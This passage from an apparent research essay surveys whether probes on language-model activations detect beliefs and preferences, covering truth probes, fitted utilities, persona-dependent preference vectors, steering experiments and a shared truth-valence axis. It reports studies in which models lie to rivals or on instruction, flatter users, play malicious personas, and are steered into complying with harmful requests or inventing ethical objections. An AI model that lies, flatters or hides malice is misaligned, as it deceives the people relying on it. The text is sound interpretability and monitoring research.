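Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for a belief, and truth probes come closest to meeting the accuracy condition. They do very well on simple facts that the model has learned, but less well on statements that take several steps to check. They partly meet the coherence condition. In the middle layers, a single direction can separate true from false for a statement, its negation and a pair of statements joined by "and", but a paraphrase may still change the probe's output. Probes meet the uniformity condition across subjects such as cities and Spanish vocabulary, but not across tasks, prompts and roles.

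The evidence for use is the most limited. Marks and Tegmark changed whether a model labelled statements as true, and Ravfogel and colleagues changed how a model completed statements. Both experiments tested only how a model reports facts. A belief should also guide decisions, as a belief that it will rain guides advice about taking an umbrella. Belief Dominance comes closer to measuring what drives an answer, but it responds so strongly to instructions that it may be measuring acceptance rather than belief.

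A probe that met all four conditions would still not reveal what a model wants, though it would help us learn more from the model's choices. If the agent at the two doors takes B and the probe reads 0.1 for the agent's credence that door A is open, the agent's utility for what lies behind A could be anything below 30. With a reading of 1, it could be anything below 3. Without the choice, neither reading would limit the utility.

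In the game with allies and rivals, the model tells allies the truth and rivals the opposite. A perfect truth probe gives the same reading for a secret value of 1 whoever is asking, so if allies and rivals are equally common, that reading predicts the model's answer no better than chance. The probe trained only on allies predicted the answers to rivals almost perfectly, but it did so by combining what the model knew with how the model treated the person asking.

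## What probes for preferences and goals detect

Researchers can label a truth probe's training data by checking statements against the world, but, as Chalmers points out, a probe for goals needs another source of labels. The model's own statements are one candidate. Chalmers tentatively suggests that a method for locating facts in a network might extend to goals through sentences such as "My goal is that …". But a probe trained on such sentences might only predict how the model describes itself, which may differ from what drives its behavior.

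Researchers can also train a probe on the model's choices. The theorems about choice show that these don't determine both beliefs and wants, but researchers can collect thousands of choices, and these are at least something the model does.

### From choices to utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of how the world might be, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. They showed the pairs in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always picks the first option is counted as indifferent.

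To turn the answers into utilities, they fitted what statisticians call a Thurstonian model. It assumes that the utility of an option x wobbles from one occasion to the next around a mean μ(x), with variance σ²(x), and that the language model picks whichever option has the higher utility at that moment. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))].

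The function Φ comes from the bell curve and turns a distance into a probability. Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(2) is about 0.98.

Suppose a model can write a story, solve an equation or draft a scam email, and the utility of each option has a variance of 0.5, so the square root of any two options' summed variances is 1. The model picks the story over the equation 69% of the time and the equation over the scam 93% of the time. Since Φ(0.5) is 0.69 and Φ(1.5) is 0.93, the story's mean utility is 0.5 above the equation's, and the equation's is 1.5 above the scam's. Only differences matter, so we can set the equation's mean utility to 0.

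| Choice | Difference in mean utility | Share of choices for the first option |
|---|---|---|
| Story or equation | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 69% |
| Equation or scam email | 0 − (−1.5) = 1.5 | 93% |
| Story or scam email | 0.5 − (−1.5) = 2 | 98% |

The first two rows set the utilities, and the third is a prediction. If the model chose the scam email over the story most of the time, its preferences would be circular, and no set of utilities would fit them. In the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular.

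Mazeika and colleagues used fitted utilities as labels, training linear probes to predict the mean and variance of each option's utility from a model's activations. In larger models, the probes predicted pairwise choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did.

But these labels also depend on beliefs. Utilities fitted to choices would put "try door A" below "try door B" both for the agent that thinks door A is locked and for the agent that dislikes what is behind it. Similarly, more capable language models gave "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" roughly the average of their utilities for the individual candidates, weighted by how likely each was. They also valued a starting situation according to the outcomes it would probably lead to, and this pattern disappeared when Mazeika and colleagues replaced realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones. Persuading such a model that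 a different candidate will win should therefore change the utility of a Democratic victory without changing how much it likes any candidate. The probe predicts something close to the value of a proposition in Jeffrey's theory, which already includes probabilities.

It is also unclear how much these preferences guide what the models do. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility in a little over 60% of cases. Their best-known result is that GPT-4o's utilities imply a trade of roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They calculated that ratio from curves fitted to many separate answers, and GPT-4o may deny any such preference if asked directly.

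### A direction that predicts choices

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) used choices more directly linked to action: they gave a model two tasks and let it choose which to complete. The 6,000 tasks included real requests to ChatGPT, everyday instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests, and prompts that set one value against another. After fitting utilities to the choices, they trained a linear probe on 4,000 tasks, tuned it on 1,000 and tested it on the other 1,000. They call the probe's weights the preference vector.

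The probe reads the activation at the marker that ends the user's turn. The prompt contains only one task, so the probe has to score that task without comparing it to another. The table gives the correlation between the probe's predictions and the fitted utilities, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | New tasks | New tasks on a topic left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.867 | 0.834 |
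| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.943 | 0.872 |

A probe could score well just by recognising what a task is about. If a model likes mathematics, a mathematics detector will predict many of its choices. To test how well content alone predicts choices, Gilg and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate network that represents a text's content as numbers. The encoder's probe did worse for both models, and the gap was wider on topics left out of training. But the encoder is much smaller than either language model, so part of the gap could arise because it represents the tasks less well.

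A better test keeps the task fixed and changes the preference. Gilg and colleagues added sentences such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese" to the prompt and measured how the model's choices and the probe's scores changed. On tasks that matched the subject, the two changes correlated at about 0.95. The correlation was 0.88 when the task combined a subject the model had been told to like with a type of work it had been told to dislike, such as a mathematics problem about cheese. In the subtlest version, two ten-sentence biographies differed only in whether one sentence said the character was fascinated or bored by a subject. Of 50 tasks, the one matching that subject had the largest difference in probe score in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

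These experiments vary a model's tastes while the facts stay the same. A decoder for wants also has to handle cases where the model's beliefs about a task change but its tastes don't. For example, a model might be reluctant to explain how to open a lock until it learns that the person asking owns the door. Its choice would change even though its tastes hadn't, and the output of a probe trained to predict choices should change too. The cheese prompts and the biographies don't show whether any part of the probe's signal would stay the same in such a case.

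### When the character changes

Language models can play characters whose preferences are very different from those of their default helpful assistant. Gilg and colleagues wrote a prompt for an evil character, Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty for its own sake. They paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic, added replies that complied, and recorded the probe's score at the end of each reply. The table shows the average score for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones.

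| Character | Preference vector | Text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Default assistant | −4.52 | −3.23 |
| Damien Kross | +1.15 | −1.01 |

The gap changed sign for the preference vector but not for the encoder. A probe that detected only harmful content would have given similar numbers in both rows. The encoder read the same conversations, including the description of Kross, and its gap shrank by about two-thirds, so much of the shift could be detected from the text alone. The preference vector's gap clearly changed sign only in Gemma at the end of the reply. It shrank towards zero without changing sign in Qwen at the end of the reply, and in both models at the end of the request.

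A broader experiment on Gemma used seven characters: the assistant, Kross, a mathematician, a strategist who craves influence, a contrarian, a slacker, and Aura, an AI that says it has subjective experience. Gilg and colleagues measured each character's utilities separately and tested how well a probe trained on one character predicted another's. If the assistant's probe only detected what the assistant would like, it should predict Kross's utilities about as well as the assistant's own utilities do. Those correlate with Kross's at −0.146, whereas the probe reached +0.243 when applied to activations from the model in character as Kross. Probes likewise outperformed the training character's own utilities in all 42 pairings of a training character with a different test character.

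Some of what the probe detects is therefore common to several characters, but not enough to predict an unfamiliar character's preferences reliably. With a correlation of 0.243, the probe accounts for about 6% of the variation in Kross's preferences. In the pairings that left out the assistant, the probes' predictions matched the preferences of the character used in training (average correlation 0.67) more closely than those of the character the model was playing (0.43). Training on several characters improves predictions for new ones. With 2,000 training tasks in total, the average correlation for characters outside the training set rose from 0.49 with one training character to 0.71 with four.

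Prompts are a mild way to change what a model prefers, and safety researchers worry more about changes made by training. The evidence on whether probes still work after such training conflicts. A probe from the ordinary version of a small Llama model beat the baseline on all eleven versions that other researchers had trained to have a particular character, including one that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice. But when Gilg and colleagues trained a sadistic character into Qwen, the probes barely transferred. The assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe had a correlation of 0.05 with the assistant's. A probe trained on the sadist's own choices reached 0.71, so the sadist's preferences could still be read, but along a different direction. Gilg and colleagues suggest that smaller models may represent the preferences of different characters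 along shared directions, while larger models have enough capacity to represent them separately.

### Pushing the choice

To test whether the direction affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to the activations over one task's words and subtracted it over the other's, at layer 23 of Gemma. The strength was at most 6% of the activations' average length. Across 150 pairs of tasks, the probability that Gemma chose a given task rose from about 1% when they subtracted the direction over that task's words to about 99% when they added it. A random direction of the same size had no effect. They chose the 6% limit after seeing the results, because Gemma's text becomes less coherent at higher strengths, but an effect this large doesn't depend on the exact limit.

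The same vector worked on Gemma's other characters, moving the average probability from about 5% to about 95%. It even made Kross pick helpful tasks. This is evidence against the idea that the vector just makes the model follow its character description more closely, because Kross should then have picked the harmful task regardless of which task the vector was applied to.

The vector might still mark a task as the one to do next without making it more attractive. Gilg and colleagues concede that they haven't ruled out every explanation based on how much a task stands out. They trained the probe on prompts with a single task, which had nothing to stand out from, so that explanation is less likely. But each of those prompts asked for the task to be done, so the vector might encode readiness to comply. Its effects in open conversation partly fit this explanation. Adding the vector raised Gemma's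 compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, and subtracting it made Gemma refuse ordinary requests. But under strong positive steering, Gemma also sometimes turned work away as beneath it, which is hard to describe as compliance.

In one experiment by Gilg and colleagues, a finance chief asks Gemma for help with an email that would tip off a friend about an unannounced company takeover. Gemma normally points out the problem, but adding the preference vector over the incriminating passage suppressed the warning. Subtracting it over the matching passage in an innocent version of the email made Gemma invent an ethical problem in 49% of trials, compared with 2% when a neutral passage was steered instead. If steering changed only what Gemma wants, its account of what the email says should have stayed the same. Steering may have changed how Gemma understood the passage, or it may have made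 Gemma reluctant, and Gemma then made up a reason for its reluctance. Asking the steered model plain factual questions about the email could help distinguish these explanations.

The steering barely worked on Qwen. In a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, pushing for a task instead of against it raised the probability of choosing it by at most 6 percentage points, compared with 94 on Gemma, and much stronger pushes produced no clear trend. Yet Qwen's probe is more accurate than Gemma's, so a probe can predict preferences well even when steering hardly changes them. Qwen's design may be part of the reason. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, and Gilg and colleagues point out that steering along a single direction tends to have less effect on such models.

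Even in Gemma, the direction is not the only place where preferences are stored. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from the activations, Gemma's usual choice stayed the same for 98% to 99% of pairs. Removing a random direction disturbed the choices more. They also removed the direction and trained a new probe on what was left, repeating this several times. The later probes predicted choices on familiar topics nearly as well as the first, but did badly on new topics. Gilg and colleagues therefore claim only that a direction which predicts and steers preferences exists, not that it is unique. Gemma's choices respond to the direction when someone steers with it, but the removal result suggests that Gemma can choose without it.

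### The model or the character

If a model's preferences belong to the characters it plays, a probe that correctly detects them in one role provides little evidence about what the same network will do in another. Similarly, an actor playing a man who is afraid of a particular door will avoid it on stage but may well leave through it after the show.

Some researchers picture every character as a mask worn by one underlying agent, the "Shoggoth". If that agent had preferences of its own, they might affect every probe reading. Gilg and colleagues tested for this by removing whatever the training character and the current character could explain from the probes' predictions, then comparing the remainder with each of the other characters' utilities. The remainder resembled the assistant's preferences about as much as the strategist's and Aura's, and slightly less than the mathematician's. So there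 is no sign that the assistant is the underlying agent. But the comparison could only reveal a hidden agent whose preferences resembled those of one of the characters tested.

The preference vector seems to represent whatever the current character favours, rather than cruelty or kindness in particular. Adding it while Gemma played Kross raised an AI judge's rating of how evil the answers were from 3.1 to 4.9. Adding it to the default assistant left the rating at about 1.0, the bottom of the scale. Truth directions similarly followed the model's role in the conversations that Lampinen and colleagues replayed. The preference vector also separates true statements from false ones, which makes it harder to interpret as purely a signal of preference.

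To predict behaviour, one needs to know which character will be active and what that character prefers. Which character is active depends on the network and its circumstances, and the preference vector was not trained to detect it. A sudden change in the vector's readings might be a useful warning that the role has changed, but the new readings would be hard to interpret because the vector transfers only partially between characters.

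### Having a want and representing one

Language models represent other people's attitudes, so a probe for "wanting" may detect what someone else wants rather than what the model wants. Similarly, a reader can know that Anna Karenina wants to leave her husband without sharing that desire.

In *Beyond Words*, Jafari, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the beliefs, desires and intentions of people in written conversations from the activations of LLaMA-3 models. In some conversations, two people divide up food, water and firewood for a picnic, and in others, a buyer and a seller haggle over used goods. A linear probe on the last token's activation did poorly on the picnic negotiations, getting both people entirely right in at most 4% of cases on the 8-billion-parameter model. LatentQA, which trains another language model to answer questions about the activations from the whole conversation,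 got both people right in 46% of cases at a middle layer. For the haggling, its predictions accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the two sides' prices.

LatentQA's lead is hard to interpret. Its decoder has the activations for every word, so it could reconstruct much of the conversation and infer what the speakers want. The model under study would then have supplied only the transcript. Jafari and colleagues found that editing the activations to strengthen a speaker's beliefs, desires or intentions improved the model's replies. The edited replies won 63% of comparisons with unedited ones for the 3-billion-parameter model and 67% for the 8-billion-parameter model. This suggests that the model can use information about a speaker's beliefs, desires and intentions. But it uses that information to reply suitably to someone else, which doesn't require it to have the same desires itself.

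The distinction is harder to draw for a language model than for a shop assistant, because the model also produces its own replies by representing a character. When it writes a story in which Anna wants to open door A, strengthening its representation of that desire should make it write that Anna walks to the door. The assistant's preferences differ from Anna's in that they control what the model itself does, such as which of two tasks it completes. The preference vector has this kind of control in Gemma. Probing for a picnicker's wishes does not test for it.

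Moral knowledge raises a similar problem. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained probes for six moral themes, such as care, fairness and loyalty, on models that had only learned to predict text. Each probe separates sentences that involve one theme from matched neutral sentences. The probes' six directions are distinct but point partly the same way, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Comparable probes for non-moral concepts averaged 0.013. Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas, such as one in which a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because the proper procedure would take hours. These probes distinguished dilemmas from neutral text 94.2% of the time.

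The labels in that study don't mark which side of a dilemma is right or which side the model would take. Kross needs to recognise cruelty at least as well as the assistant does, because he seeks it out. A model could score perfectly on all six probes and still prefer the harmful option every time. If a model lacked moral concepts, we could conclude that it has no wants framed in those terms, but finding the concepts doesn't show which side it prefers.

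A third kind of probe detects which of two answers raters preferred. Such a preference looks closer to a want, because developers train models to produce the answers raters prefer. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained three small models with six methods for learning from preferences. Before and after this training, they gave each model a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt, subtracted one activation from the other, and trained a probe to tell from the difference which answer was preferred. If training on raters' preferences gave a model a want that this probe could detect, every method that worked should have made the probe more accurate.

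Two of the training methods, KTO and GRPO, made the preferred answers easier for the probe to pick out, and two others barely changed its accuracy. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, made the preferred answers harder to pick out in the Llama and Qwen models. Yet both models answered test questions slightly better after DPO, with scores rising from 6.33 to 6.45 for Llama and from 7.35 to 7.39 for Qwen. A model can evidently behave as raters would like while the distinction between preferred and rejected answers becomes harder to read from its activations. The reverse is also possible, because a model that represented exactly what raters like could use that information to flatter them.

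### Goals in agents that move around

Navigation tasks avoid the shortage of labels because researchers can assign the goal themselves. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate grids towards a goal square. The model received the entire grid as text and moved one square at a time. Its moves became less accurate as the grids grew larger and more maze-like, but rotating or reflecting a grid did not significantly change their accuracy.

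They looked for a representation of the grid in the model's activations just before it began to reason. Each probe takes an activation and the coordinates of a square, and outputs whether the square holds the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. A small neural network probe classified 75.7% of squares correctly on 11 by 11 grids, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The decoded maps often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal, but the best guess for the goal's position was on average less than two steps from the true position.

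Arghal and colleagues used the decoded maps to test whether the model's mistakes came from a wrong picture of the grid. Averaged over the different settings, about 58% of the moves that were bad on the true grid were good on the decoded one. A sensible goal and a false map could together explain these moves, which is the kind of explanation that belief and want are supposed to provide. Some of the matches must be accidental, since the agent has only four moves and often more than one is good. Overall, the model's moves fitted the true grid somewhat better than the decoded one (about 87% against 82.5%), so the decoded map can't be an exact copy of what guides the model. Allowing several candidate positions for the agent and the goal made the decoded grid fit better than the true one, but more candidates also let more moves count as good.

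A separate decoder tested for plans by predicting the next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't work out later moves from its own earlier guesses. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Before reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. While the next move became easier to decode, the map probe's accuracy fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after it. Larger decoders did no better than medium-sized ones, which suggests that the decoder was not simply solving the maze itself.

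Arghal and colleagues decoded plans separately from the map, but they did not decode the goal separately. The goal was one of the types of square that the map probe could identify. Every grid had one goal square, and the task was always to reach it, so the belief "the goal square is here" and the aim "I am trying to get here" applied to the same place. The probe could have detected either, and an onlooker with no interest in reaching the square would also have the belief.

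Attempts to intervene didn't settle the matter. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. Replacing them at a single layer, at the tokens where the map probe works, didn't change the model's moves. The moves changed only when they replaced the activations at every layer at once, either at the tokens that spell out the grid or at the token just before the answer. Replacing them at the grid tokens is close to showing the model a different grid, so it doesn't isolate a goal.

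Other cited work found planning in a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, and maps in transformers trained to solve mazes. The same difficulty can arise in both cases. If the marked squares in Sokoban are always the target, finding them represented inside the network shows that it has information about where they are, but more evidence is needed to show that it is aiming for them.

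The model's behaviour gave the clearest sign that it wanted something it hadn't been assigned. In some grids, Arghal and colleagues left a key but no door. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves took it towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from games that keys are associated with progress. But that could mean that it likes keys or that it believes it will need one. Telling it that the key opens nothing should correct the false belief without changing the liking. The map probe couldn't have helped, because it had no category for keys.

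An experimenter could decode a goal separately from a map by putting a red square and a blue square in every grid and varying which one the prompt names as the destination. The decoded map should stay the same when the instruction changes, and the decoded goal should stay the same when the squares move. This method would still find only goals that someone had assigned. If training had given the model a preference for keys, there would be no label for it, and a probe could find it only if someone already suspected it was there.

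## Whether the true and the good share one direction

Truth probes and preference probes could both be detecting a single signal that marks a claim or an option as favourable. If so, steering a model's beliefs would also steer its wants. Lu, Song and Wang (2025) argue for such a signal in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*. They call it the Valence-Assent Axis, where valence is how good or bad something is and assent is agreement that a claim is true.

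### An axis found in opinions

Lu and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 48 layers. They gave it 175 statements on 40 topics, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." The model responded to each statement in two formats: a choice between A for support and B for opposition, and a number from 0 to 9.

To find the axis, they took the last token's activations for 134 of the statements and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. The method uses no labels, but they had picked the 134 statements so that the model supported about half, which made the difference between support and opposition a likely source of variation. At layer 28, the first component explained 26.3% of the variation, and its correlation with the model's choices was 0.892. No other component's correlation reached 0.3. They chose layer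 28 because the components from the two answer formats were most alike there.

Steering along this direction changed the model's ratings of the statements. It also changed whether the model called news headlines positive or negative, even though it answered with the letters M and N. In another test, the model chose between two words after a meaningless string of X's. When one word was good and the other bad, as with "correct" and "incorrect", steering pushed the model towards or away from the good word. The fitted effect was 0.795 for these pairs. For neutral pairs such as "apple" and "banana", it was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero.

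To compare this direction with truth, Lu and colleagues asked the model whether statements such as "a comes before b" were right or wrong. They called the first component of the model's activations on this task the truth axis. The statements' positions along the two axes correlated at 0.995. The correlation was 0.988 when they repeated the comparison with sums such as "1 + 2 = 4", and 0.964 with an axis from judging words as positive or negative.

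### What a correlation of 0.995 shows

Two perpendicular directions can produce a correlation this high. Suppose each activation has only two entries. True statements cluster around (3, 3) and an equal number of false ones around (−3, −3), with independent noise of standard deviation 0.3 on each entry. The variance along each axis is 3² + 0.3² = 9.09 and the covariance is 3 × 3 = 9, so positions along the two perpendicular axes have a correlation of 9/9.09, or about 0.99. The correlation is high only because both axes separate the true statements from the false ones. Among the true statements alone, it is zero.

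Principal component analysis would return the diagonal through both clusters here, rather than either axis. Positions along the diagonal correlate almost perfectly with positions along either axis, even though the diagonal lies at 45 degrees to each, a cosine of only 0.71.

Lu and colleagues also compare the directions by correlating the entries of the two vectors. This correlation is close to the cosine of the angle between them if the entries average about zero. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the opinion axis has a correlation of 0.640 with the truth axis and 0.556 with the word-valence axis, or angles of roughly 50 and 56 degrees. Across all eight models tested, the correlation ranges from 0.382 to 0.804 for truth and from 0.327 to 0.684 for valence.

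These figures show a real overlap, since random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity near zero. Even the directions from the two answer formats for the same opinions had a similarity of only 0.761, so 0.640 is fairly high for this method. But probes whose directions overlap this much can still give almost opposite readings in a new situation. In the game with allies and rivals, this happened with Jayabahu's ally-only truth probe and the probe trained on both groups when they were applied to rivals the model always lied to, although the cosine between the two probes at the last layer was 0.53 to 0.59 in four models trained by reward.

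The angle between two probes can also make them look more different than they are. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* points out that a model's activations vary mainly along a small share of directions, fewer than 100 of 8,192 in its data. Two probes may therefore differ mostly in directions along which the activations hardly vary. The paper's alternative measure gives more weight to directions with more variation, which amounts to correlating the probes' scores on the test statements. This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

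The 0.995 is good evidence that the opinion axis could stand in for the truth axis on statements about letters. It doesn't show what would happen where truth and goodness differ, because they never differ in those statements. Whenever the model accepts one, it is also about to answer with a favourable word, "right".

### Reasoning that follows the verdict

The steering experiments are stronger evidence, and the objection about correlations doesn't apply to them. Lu and colleagues asked the model whether pairs of words were in alphabetical order and had it write out its reasoning before answering. When they steered it away from the correct answer, its reasoning often changed to match the wrong one. For example, it defended the claim that "ice" comes before "house" by writing that "i" comes before "h". On a question about toads and frogs, it stressed their differences when steered towards "no"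 and their shared classification when steered towards "yes".

Another language model graded the reasoning, after its grades had been checked against those of human experts. On 30 factual questions, steering against the truth produced more arguments that were consistent with the answer but factually wrong in all eight models, which ranged from 3 to 72 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. Only four models, all from the Qwen family, were accurate enough to include in the alphabetical task.

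Steering also shifted the model's position in open-ended arguments about 30 debatable claims, such as "Aliens have visited Earth." At full strength, 66.7% of the arguments were still sound when Lu and colleagues steered the model to oppose the claims, compared with 36.7% when they steered it to support them. This is unsurprising, since the claims included conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, which are easier to oppose honestly.

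Steering along a direction derived from opinions can change a model's answers about the alphabet, which would be surprising if values and facts had entirely separate machinery. But the opinion direction overlaps with the truth direction, so each step along it also moves the activations about 0.64 of a step along the truth direction, which could explain the changed answers. An experimenter could remove the overlapping part from the opinion direction and steer with the remainder, which would be about 77% as long. If that still changed opinions but no longer changed answers about the alphabet, the model's opinions and its factual answers would be separable.

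It is also unclear whether steering changes what the model believes. Steering against the truth produced more cases in which the model reasoned correctly from the right facts and then gave an answer that contradicted its reasoning.

### Truth in a preference probe

Gilg and colleagues found a similar connection starting from preferences. They trained their preference vector only on a model's choices between tasks, yet it also separates true claims from false ones. They tested it on 500 true and 500 false everyday factual claims, all of which both of their models had judged correctly three times out of three. They either asked the model to say the claim or presented it as an answer the model had already given.

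The average scores for true and false statements differed by about 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma and 1.27 on Qwen. If the scores follow bell curves, a random true statement and a random false one would score in the expected order about 91% of the time on Gemma and 82% on Qwen.

The comparison probe, trained on a text encoder's output, did about as well at separating true from false. Some of the separation may therefore come from features of the text that any good representation of its content would capture, so the result doesn't have to mean that the model's preferences and beliefs share a signal.

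When a prompt described Gemma as a compulsive liar disgusted by accuracy, the difference between true and false statements along the vector went from +1.9 to −1.84 standard deviations. Gemma still had its knowledge of everyday facts, so the vector was not a stable measure of that knowledge.

### Four explanations

Several different signals could link truth and goodness in these experiments, and they predict different results.

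| What the shared signal could be | What would favour this explanation |
|---|---|
| One score for every judgement, to which truth and goodness both contribute | Unwelcome truths score lower than welcome ones, even when the model calls both true |
| The "yes" or "no" that the model is about to give | The signal follows the answer when the model makes a mistake or lies on instruction |
| A liking for saying true things, acquired in training as an assistant | The link is weak or absent in base models, which have learned only to predict text |
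| A general sense of "correct" learned from language | The link already exists in base models and extends to matters such as grammar |

More than one of these could be right. For example, a base model could have a general sense of correctness that later training turns into a preference for saying true things.

### Mistakes and instructions to lie

The models got many of the letter questions wrong, which is already some evidence for the explanation based on the answer a model is about to give. Lu and colleagues tested whether scores along their axis predicted a model's own answers or the correct ones.

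| Model | Answers correct | AUROC for the model's answer | AUROC for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 69% | 0.999 | 0.719 |
| Mistral 7B | 51% | 1.000 | 0.887 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 0.986 | 0.916 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 69% | 0.969 | 0.748 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 51% | 1.000 | 0.706 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 92% | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 90% | 0.978 | 0.961 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 78% | 0.938 | 0.999 |

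In seven of the eight models, the scores predicted the model's own answer better than the correct one. Gemma answered at roughly chance level, yet its scores predicted those answers perfectly, so "truth axis" is a misleading name for what the method found in that model. In the largest model, the one exception, the scores followed the correct answer even though the model got 22% of the questions wrong. That is hard to explain if the scores represent only the answer the model is about to give.

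We would also expect a probe for belief to predict the model's wrong answers, since the model may sincerely believe them. Lies are more informative because the model's answer then differs from its belief. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told models to assess statements incorrectly. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on simple affirmative statements fell from 97% to 10%. Linear probes could still predict the instructed answer from the activations, which Long and colleagues take as a sign that the model keeps the facts and reverses its answer late in processing. But when every instruction is to lie, the required answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe that detects the required answer also detects the truth, with the sign reversed.

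Jayabahu's game avoids this problem by training a probe on honest answers and then applying it to dishonest ones, where its output can match the required answer instead of the truth. The same test of the Valence-Assent Axis would require finding the axis in honest judgements and then asking the letter questions with an instruction to lie.

However, the answer the model is about to give can't explain every result. Steering favoured good words over bad ones even when nobody had asked a yes-or-no question. The preference vector also separated true statements from false ones when the model was asked only to say a statement, not to judge it.

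The compulsive liar prefers saying false things, so its reversed scores fit the explanation based on a liking for saying true things. This evidence is weaker because the text encoder's scores also reversed when the prompt demanded lies. The encoder doesn't choose tasks, so its reversal must come from how it represents the prompt and the statement together.

Truth probes can behave quite differently when a model plays a character. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures and generic characters from the past. They tested it on false statements that the character would have believed, such as a nineteenth-century scientist's belief that an invisible aether carries light. Training the model on answers in character moved the probe's scores for these statements by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average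 for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. When challenged, the trained model defended the statements 14.2% of the time.

This suggests that a truth probe and a preference vector can diverge, but the comparison isn't direct. The studies used different models and different characters, and a scientist who sincerely believes in the aether is not like a compulsive liar. Sturgeon and colleagues also took their readings from statements in the user's message, whereas the truth directions that followed the model's role in the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues mostly involved answers attributed to the model. A probe may be steadier when the model is reading a claim than when it is making one. Applying both kinds of probe to the same statements and characters in one model would allow a direct comparison.

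### Before assistant training

Lu and colleagues tested only models trained to follow instructions. They suspect that the axis first appears while a model learns to predict text and that later training refines it, but they leave this to future work.

The best evidence from base models compares moral goodness with grammatical correctness rather than with truth. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) used 17 sentences about actions ranging from very immoral to very moral, each in four versions with different numbers of grammatical errors. Across the 68 sentences, people's ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated, at 0.05, while the correlation for Qwen2.5 7B was 0.46. The model gave a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop a grammar score of −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10, but gave 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water.

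This design avoids the problem with the two clusters. Morality and grammar vary independently across the sentences, so accurate, separate readings of the two would be nearly uncorrelated. Instead, the sentences' positions along the moral and grammatical directions in the activations were strongly correlated, up to 0.75 in Qwen2.5 7B. Cho and colleagues found significant correlations in both the base and instruction-trained versions of three models.

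Reversing the moral component of the activations while the models rated grammar moved their ratings closer to people's. It also improved their estimates of how valuable objects were. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation with actual prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55. The moral signal had evidently been interfering with judgements of both grammar and value.

These results support the idea that models learn a general sense of "correct" from language. English uses "good" for deeds, sentences and purchases, and a model trained on text could learn to represent them in similar ways. But the models don't simply put grammar and morality on one scale, because moral content distorted their grammar ratings while grammatical errors hardly affected their moral ratings. Several stronger models also kept grammar and morality apart in their ratings, although GPT-5.4 Nano's estimates of economic value still correlated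 at 0.46 with the morality of the surrounding sentence.

None of these sentences tested truth. A direct test would run the preference vector's true-or-false comparison on a base model, but researchers would first need a direction that doesn't depend on an assistant's choices. Without that test, the overlap between morality and grammar makes a general sense of correctness plausible, but it doesn't rule out a preference for saying true things that develops later in training.

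Assistant training changes how models represent truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tested probes trained on several kinds of factual truth on cases where a model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user. In Llama-70B, the probes' AUROC was 0.74 for the base model but 0.62 for the chat version. Assistant training made the model represent lies told to please a user less like other falsehoods, so results from a base model may not carry over to the assistant built from it.

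### Unwelcome truths

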